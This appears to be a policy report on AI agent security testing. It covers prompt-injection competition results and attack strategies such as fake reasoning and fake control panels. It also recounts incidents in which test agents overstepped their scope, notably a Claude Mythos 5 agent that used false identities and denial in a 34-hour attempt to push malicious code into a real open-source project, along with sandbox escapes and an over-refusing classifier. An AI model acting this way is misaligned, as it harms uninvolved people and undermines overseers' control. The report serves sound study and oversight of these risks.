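Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable to attack during computer use. Attacks on it succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, compared with 8.9% when it called functions. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable during computer use, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%. Dziemian and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 was the only model for which function calling was not the most vulnerable setting, but their own figures for Gemini contradict this. Only about 60 attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded across all three settings, so one or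 two easy scenarios could account for much of the difference between its computer-use and function-calling rates.

Planted text may be harder to recognise in a screenshot. When an agent calls a function, a product review arrives in a field labelled as a review. In a screenshot, an advertisement appears alongside the page's real buttons and notices, and the model has to infer from the layout who wrote what. Developers may also have collected fewer screenshot attacks for training. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that training might also explain the low rate of successful attacks on coding agents, because the scenarios may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

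The competition had only eight computer-use scenarios, so its results for computer-use agents are less certain than those for the other kinds of agent. The agents worked on simple web pages that Gray Swan had built for tasks such as booking, approving requests and moderating content. They had no terminal or accounts on real websites, so participants could not have found anything like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which exploited flaws in the surrounding software.

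### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Gray Swan selected up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all. It ran them on the original models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. It was 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are much higher than in the competition because each attack had already succeeded against at least one model.

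Attacks that had beaten a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones. The 44 attacks selected from those that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a less resistant model, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work on a poorly trained model but fail on a better one. However, participants could develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it for harder ones, so an attack that eventually beat Opus 4.5 may already have beaten several others. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates. Looking only at attacks by participants who had tried no other model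 beforehand would help separate this effect from that of a shared weakness.

Attackers can practise on the most resistant model available and expect the attacks that succeed to work on many others, but developers learn little about a strong model by testing it with attacks that worked on weak ones.

Gray Swan also used this pattern to decide what it could safely publish. It released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL but worked on none of the closed models. Each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while CAISI and UK AISI receive all the attacks. The institutes can therefore study weaknesses common to several companies' models, which no single developer can do. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests.

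Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. Imitating the markers that separate parts of the model's input worked in 4.0%, and appealing to emotion in 1.6%. Most strategies worked in 3% to 4% of attempts, and attempts combined about four strategies on average. So skill in carrying out the strategies may have mattered more than the choice of strategy.

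Some attacks needed only minor changes to work in many scenarios. The largest group of near-identical attacks combined a claim that the model was in a simulation with a fake control panel. Its 63 successful attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses the models share. However, one participant wrote all 63, so the wide coverage also reflects that person's persistence in reusing the same idea.

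### What a rate of 0.5% means

A busy agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. If 1,000 of them were hostile, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Even the best result in the Arena therefore does not justify leaving an agent unprotected. But the calculation assumes that any given hostile text has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the Arena did not measure that chance.

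The 0.5% is an average over attempts of very different quality. Many were experiments that participants didn't consider worth submitting. Participants' skill and effort also varied widely, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

Suppose one attacker in 100 has a text that works half the time, and the other 99 have texts that never work. The average success rate is again 0.5%. If 1,000 attackers chosen at random each send one text, the chance of at least one success is still about 99%. But if one attacker chosen at random sends the same text 1,000 times, the chance is only about 1%, because it depends almost entirely on whether that attacker has the working text.

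This example is extreme, but rerunning other attacks showed the same pattern. When Gray Swan repeated the selected attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. Someone who already has a working attack on Opus 4.5 can therefore expect to need about two tries, rather than the 200 implied by the average rate.

On another Gray Swan benchmark, which uses especially strong attacks, the independence assumption fails badly at 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply about 38% for 10 attempts, fairly close to the reported rate, but more than 99% for 100.

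Participants in the Arena could see the conversation and knew the exact target, while a real attacker usually has to guess both. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. Both differences make the Arena's success rates higher than an ordinary attacker could expect against a finished product.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. The success rates count discarded experiments as attempts, and in most scenarios an attack counted as a failure if the agent revealed the harmful action it had taken. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action about four times as often as attacks on it were counted as successful. More skilled attackers might also have done better against the same models. The researchers also warn that the absolute rates don't measure security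 in real use, which is easier to defend.

The rates are more useful for comparing models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and those with more participants did not have clearly higher success rates. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition. The large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models.

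### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan had already run a larger competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800. They tried to make agents leak private data, pursue forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions, either by writing to the agent directly or by planting text for it to read. UK AISI sponsored the challenge, and its experts handled appeals against the automated judge's decisions. The US institute joined as co-judge on 2 April, four days before the end (Gray Swan, 2025). More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model at every kind of task. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of cases, compared with 5.7%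 for direct messages.

Zou and colleagues calculated the 27.1% by dividing successes by user sessions, and the totals imply that one session often contained several attempts. Divided by attempts, the overall success rate was about 3.4%, almost the same as the Arena's 3.2%, so the gap between 27.1% and 3.2% doesn't show that agents had become much safer. Even the per-attempt rates are only loosely comparable, because the 2025 challenge included direct attacks and the Arena usually required concealment.

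The 2025 attacks became a benchmark of 4,700 cases called ART. Models broke their rules after a single attack in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and most models failed in nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attacks. Models that were not in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were vulnerable too.

### Later rounds and newer models

The Arena has become a regular event. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers also use Gray Swan's tests to evaluate new models.

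Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark called IPI. The Arena uses the same abbreviation, so the benchmark probably uses attacks from the competition. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts |
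|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The single-attempt rate of 0.2% is not directly comparable to the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the Arena, because a benchmark leaves out the experiments that attackers discarded. The Claude models' lead is consistent with the Arena's results, but Anthropic published these figures about its own product. It has also disclosed more than its competitors. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered hijacking in four settings and showed the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks, and Google published no hijacking results for its Gemini 3 models.

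OpenAI added results for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), planted instructions succeeded on average in 3.77% of cases against Sol (the most capable version), 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol had been the most resistant of the three on Anthropic's benchmark. The ranking of such similar models evidently depends on which attacks the tester chooses.

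OpenAI has also used a replica of the Arena to test GPT-Red, a model it trains to find successful attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The human figure is surprisingly low, given that Gray Swan's collection contains 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1. The collection has at most nine per scenario, so participants must have succeeded in at least 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. OpenAI may have given people fewer tries or counted successes differently, so GPT-Red's real advantage could be smaller.

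A good attack can succeed far more often than the average for its type. An early version of GPT-Red found a form of fake reasoning that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The same general strategy worked 4.3% of the time across all models and attempts in the Arena. OpenAI has trained its released models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3, and this attack now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

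Open-weight models have improved too, at least against known attacks. Reflection AI, which develops such models, planted the same message for every model in 949 cases adapted from AgentDojo. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried out the attacker's task, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did in 32.5% of cases. Adding a short instruction to treat tool output only as data reduced that rate to 5.2%. Reflection AI cautions that these results do not cover attackers who adapt their message to the model or to the added instruction.

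Its own model, Beam, did well in that test, with a rate of 3.1%, or 0.3% with the added instruction. Gray Swan also attacked Beam with Shade, an automated system trained partly on techniques from the Arena. Shade made as many as 200 attempts in each scenario. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios.

In autumn 2026 Gray Swan began a public competition aimed at finished products. Reflection AI, a co-sponsor, describes a three-week bug bounty that pays people to find weaknesses in "production agent harnesses", the software companies use to run their models as agents. This appears to be the $300,000 challenge Gray Swan announced on 20 October. Participants attack the model together with its developer's software, so the results could show how much protection that software adds. The first Arena could not measure this because its filters were switched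 off.

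## Test agents that acted on the live internet

In the exercises described so far, the institutes attacked agents with their developers' consent. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing attacked people who had not consented and had no connection with the institute.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

UK AISI measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In late July it was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to get through three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves success. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds.

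According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions.

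| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the models by their totals, 17 for Mythos 5 and two for Sol, because UK AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. Such actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of Sol's, but the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The one Sol run with such actions involved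 a credential that another company's agent had left in public, so it might have gone differently if UK AISI had tested Sol alone.

### An attack on the wrong developers

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, with a name that happened to match a term from the range. The agent wrongly concluded that an automatic update would carry malicious code from this project to a machine inside the range. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the malicious code arrives through software the victim already trusts.

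The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code, then used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When a bystander warned in public that the code was malicious, the agent denied this and used a second account to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours. The Hacker News reports that approval would have endangered anyone who later downloaded the software.

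UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. One member of the public tested the suspicious code in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from UK AISI's technical report, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment. If the person had used an everyday computer instead, the agent might have reached their files.

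The agent also planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to read, an attempt at the kind of hijacking that CAISI studies.

UK AISI's general network security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built a system to monitor this evaluation as it ran.

### Neither a hijacking nor an escape

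This was overstepping, because UK AISI had not asked for an attack on the project and nobody had planted instructions for one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), makes the same distinction. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, so actions that result from a prompt injection are not control incidents.

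UK AISI's choices contributed, though. It had asked the agents to break into a network, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. That can't be the full explanation, because in other runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. UK AISI had also given the agents no rules for using the internet. It says it was previously unclear that models trained to behave as people intend would need them.

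None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from UK AISI's other systems. In another incident that July, OpenAI's agents did break out of an isolated evaluation. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how they exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

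In tests by Irregular, a private company, models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet because of a configuration error, although they had been told in the prompt that they had no access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. A model that has been told everything within reach is simulated could easily mistake a real website for part of the exercise. The mistake by UK AISI's agents is harder to explain because they had internet access by design.

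These incidents require different fixes. OpenAI had to fix a software flaw, and Irregular had to correct a configuration. A stronger sandbox would not have helped at UK AISI, because UK AISI had allowed the traffic.

### What Mythos 5 did when told the target was real

UK AISI wrote in August that it could not say to what extent the agent believed its targets were fictional. The agent's written reasoning contained evidence for both views. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real", but the agent then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

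The institute published follow-up experiments on 23 October. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the agent's actions up to a certain point, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

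The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked, Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would cause harm, then carried one out when allowed to continue. It also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on.

One weakness of such experiments is that the researchers presumably did not let the replayed agent attack the actual maintainer. If so, a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right, regardless of what was in the edited summary. This weakness doesn't explain the cases in which Mythos 5 accepted that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway, and those cases are the stronger evidence of a fault in the model.

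Anthropic ran its own replays, starting from a particular point in the original transcript. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of its runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because the replays started close to the attack, the 83% figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in general. But the other models usually didn't attack from the same point, so the set-up alone does not explain what happened.

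Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But monitors that read a model's reasoning may be less reliable in cases like this one. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports UK AISI's concern that faulty reasoning can make a harmful action look harmless. For example, a monitor may allow the action if the model's reasoning says "the target is simulated".

### Realistic tests and the people outside them

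An evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could do with a model has good reason to remove its filters and connect it to the internet, because a criminal would have internet access and might get past the filters. That setup also lets the agent reach people who never agreed to take part. A company that invites red-teamers accepts some risk to learn about its product, but the maintainer of a small open-source project bears the risk without the benefit.

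Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the disabled classifiers. UK AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning that agents were taking routes their testers had not intended. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, though cheating inside a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

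Realism and safety also conflicted less here than it may seem. UK AISI had granted internet access mainly so that agents could download tools, and it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. A store of approved tools inside the test environment would have met most of that need. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, because GitHub is a common source of tools and is also where the agent attacked. The controls would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block posts to it.

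After the incident, GitHub helped UK AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed a violation of its terms of service. UK AISI said it would ask METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the incident. UK AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews.

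For future evaluations, UK AISI said it would:

- add fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges and require a specific justification for any internet access;
- monitor runs as they happen, with a system that can block actions outside the scope;
- check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

It seems to have gone further on the first point. Punto Informatico reports that the institute decided to run later evaluations without internet access, and its next major range, Zero Energy, ran offline. Zero Energy simulates a company network with strong defences, and UK AISI published the results in December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol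 never succeeded. An offline test can therefore still reveal large differences in ability.

Zero Energy also had a configuration error. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router fault let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The error made the results harder to interpret, but it could not expose anyone outside the range because internet access was off. The range had no real users or human defenders, so it could not show how an agent would treat a person who obstructed it.

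### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

UK AISI had studied that question in a test of GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, and published the results on 28 September. In this test, the outsiders were simulated as well. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task and then continued from there. In some runs it created false identities, won the trust of a simulated reviewer with harmless contributions and got malicious code approved.

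Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Clearer instructions, one of the things missing in July, helped, but Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

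The two percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and three in 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The difference between the models would probably be real, but its size would be uncertain.

UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, so the rates don't measure how often Astra would complete such an attack for an ordinary customer. They are more relevant to developers and testers who run models without these classifiers, as UK AISI did in July. Even in that setting, the rates apply to an agent that has already failed at a difficult hacking task, and the rate on everyday work could be far lower.

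A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack because nothing real is at stake, or behave better because it is probably being watched. UK AISI considers this uncertainty the main limitation of its results. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, it still thinks Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

In OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

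Both sets of results can be correct. UK AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model could start as many attacks and finish fewer. Astra also often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but agents increasingly work for hours without anyone there to answer.

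### The US guidance of October 2026

CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. On reporting, they ask organisations to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Britain plans to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses in its cyber security bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

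## How findings affect products and releases

CAISI and UK AISI cannot order a developer to do anything, so the effect of a finding depends on who receives it and what they decide to do. There is good evidence that developers have repaired software and strengthened safeguards in response to the institutes' work. There is much less evidence that the findings have led to product restrictions, delayed releases or standards.

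### Repairs after a launch

OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI used in its remote-control attack on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so OpenAI learned of the flaws too late to delay the launch. OpenAI could have taken the agent offline until it had a fix, but it had one within a business day.

If CAISI had found the flaws during its early access, the launch would probably have gone ahead roughly on time, since the fix took a day. A weakness delays a release only if the company considers it too serious to ship with and needs a long time to fix it. OpenAI evidently did not consider hijacking in general too serious to ship with, since it launched ChatGPT Agent knowing that about a third of the attacks in one of its own data theft tests worked against the model.

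The evidence for this route is strong, but it comes from a single, easy case. The repair could reach every customer at once, and OpenAI does not mention having to remove any features.

### Safeguards that changed before a launch

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse and found seven universal attacks. OpenAI says it had patched all seven by launch day. This is the best-documented case of an institute changing what a company released.

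OpenAI did not make UK AISI's approval a condition of launching ChatGPT Agent, and released it before the institute had confirmed the patches. In 2026 it released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to check the final safeguards. OpenAI describes the biological work as an ongoing collaboration, deliberately not tied to any one launch, and argues that such work can achieve more than a single pre-release evaluation. That is plausible, because testers who stay involved can try to break each fix in turn, but a continuous programme has no point at which the tester must be satisfied before a product is released.

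### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was open only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Tom's Hardware, the ban included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

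The finding behind the restriction came from Amazon, not from an institute, and it concerned misuse rather than hijacking. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new. (The Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, gives a different background, a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon.)

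CAISI's known role came later, when it tested both the old and the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI's tests therefore probably helped to bring a model back after 18 days, although Anthropic does not say how much they influenced the decision.

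The episode also made the product more restrictive for users. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic passes each blocked request to the older Opus 4.8. CyberScoop reported that some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the classifier inconveniences users to block a technique that gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere.

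Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which leaves governments without a standard for when to act. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort a user needs to turn it into an attack;
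- how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because the user could have turned to a weaker model. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent might also score low, because a hijacker mainly gains access to someone else's logged-in accounts rather than a new ability. To close this gap, a scale for hijacking would have to measure what the agent could reach during the session, and whether the victim could notice the damage and undo it.

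### The lack of a publicly delayed release

In their published accounts of these exercises, the companies and the two institutes describe no release that an institute's agent-security finding delayed or cancelled. The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). UK AISI had measured the same kind of overstepping in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI based its decision on its own tests.

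A worrying result does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the simulated supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's tests, and could reasonably argue that the public version, with its classifiers switched on, was safer than the version the institute had tested.

Findings may also have delayed releases without the public knowing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. A company could have postponed one of those models after a bad result and given a different reason, or none. But NIST does not say how many of the evaluations dealt with agent security or how many led a company to change anything, so the figure does not measure CAISI's influence.

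### Who can compel a developer

NIST announced the total of 40 together with new agreements between CAISI and three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after a model's release and allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the new agreements' purposes, so developers decide what to do about CAISI's results.

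A separate testing framework, which President Trump had ordered in June, followed in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of assessments of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, intended for use before the models become widely available. Developers can decline to take part.

As described, the framework covers a model's ability to hack but not its vulnerability to hijacking. A model that is poor at hacking can still be easy to hijack, because an agent needs only its ordinary email tool to forward a mailbox to a stranger. A developer could take part in every test under the framework without learning anything about the weakness that CAISI demonstrated in ChatGPT Agent.

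The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September is also voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". They made the promise about hacking in response to agents that overstep. The auditing clause could also cover hijacking if auditors interpret it that way, since a hijacked agent is not working as its designers intended. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their word, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

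Export controls bind a company, as the Fable 5 case showed, but they are a crude way to improve security. They restrict who may use a model by nationality, whereas a hijacking flaw endangers American users as much as anyone else. They also do not specify what the developer has to fix.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its interface or source code, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55 also requires providers to carry out adversarial testing of models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk with large effects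 across the EU.

It is less clear how well the Commission's powers fit agent hijacking. They apply to models, but the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were in the software around the model. A weakness that exposes one user's session at a time might also not count as a systemic risk, unless an attacker could exploit it against very many people. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can use these powers, though the Commission could open an inquiry because of something they publish.

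### Standards for agents

CAISI's work on standards for agents began with its own findings, which is good evidence that red-teaming results can help start such work. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, citing its staff's research on agent hijacking as evidence of the risk (Federal Register, 2026). It said the answers would help it write voluntary guidelines and improve its evaluations.

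The request asked which defences work in practice, including patching, ways to undo an agent's actions, and giving an agent only the access it needs. According to MeriTalk, it covered hijacking, hidden backdoors and models that cause harm without any attacker, but excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The August framework has almost the opposite scope. American policy therefore addresses both hijacking and hacking ability, but it links only hacking ability to tests before a release, while for hijacking it may produce guidelines.

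In February CAISI launched a wider programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because websites currently treat a logged-in agent's requests as the user's own. If the agent had its own credentials, a website could allow it to read messages but block it from changing the password.

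NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also mentions security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. Such comparisons could influence developers even without legal force. A company choosing between two agents could look up how often each followed planted instructions, and a developer with a poor score could lose sales.

NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead", but progress on agents appears slow. One of its projects adapts SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems, to different uses of AI. In August 2025, NIST proposed one of these adaptations, which it calls overlays, for single agents and another for groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposals. The only draft there is an outline for predictive AI, from January. OpenAI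 launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, a month before NIST proposed the overlays, and has since withdrawn it.

CAISI has finished one set of practices for agents, the October 2026 guidance on incidents that it wrote with two other agencies. The guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with agents that exceed their limits.

Voluntary standards can still become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents may influence government purchasing, companies' checks on their suppliers and perhaps the expectations of regulators in some industries. The overlays could have a particularly direct effect, because federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems. Developers that want to sell agents to those agencies would have a commercial reason to meet the relevant controls. These effects are still forecasts, because NIST has yet to write the documents.

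### What developers gain and what they control

The main criticism of these arrangements is that the companies being tested hold most of the power. They decide which models to share and on what terms, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from UK AISI. They have also published most of what is known about the results. Almost everything known about the ChatGPT Agent attack, for example, comes from OpenAI. Finally, they can release a product without the institute's approval, and OpenAI did not wait for UK AISI to confirm its fixes.

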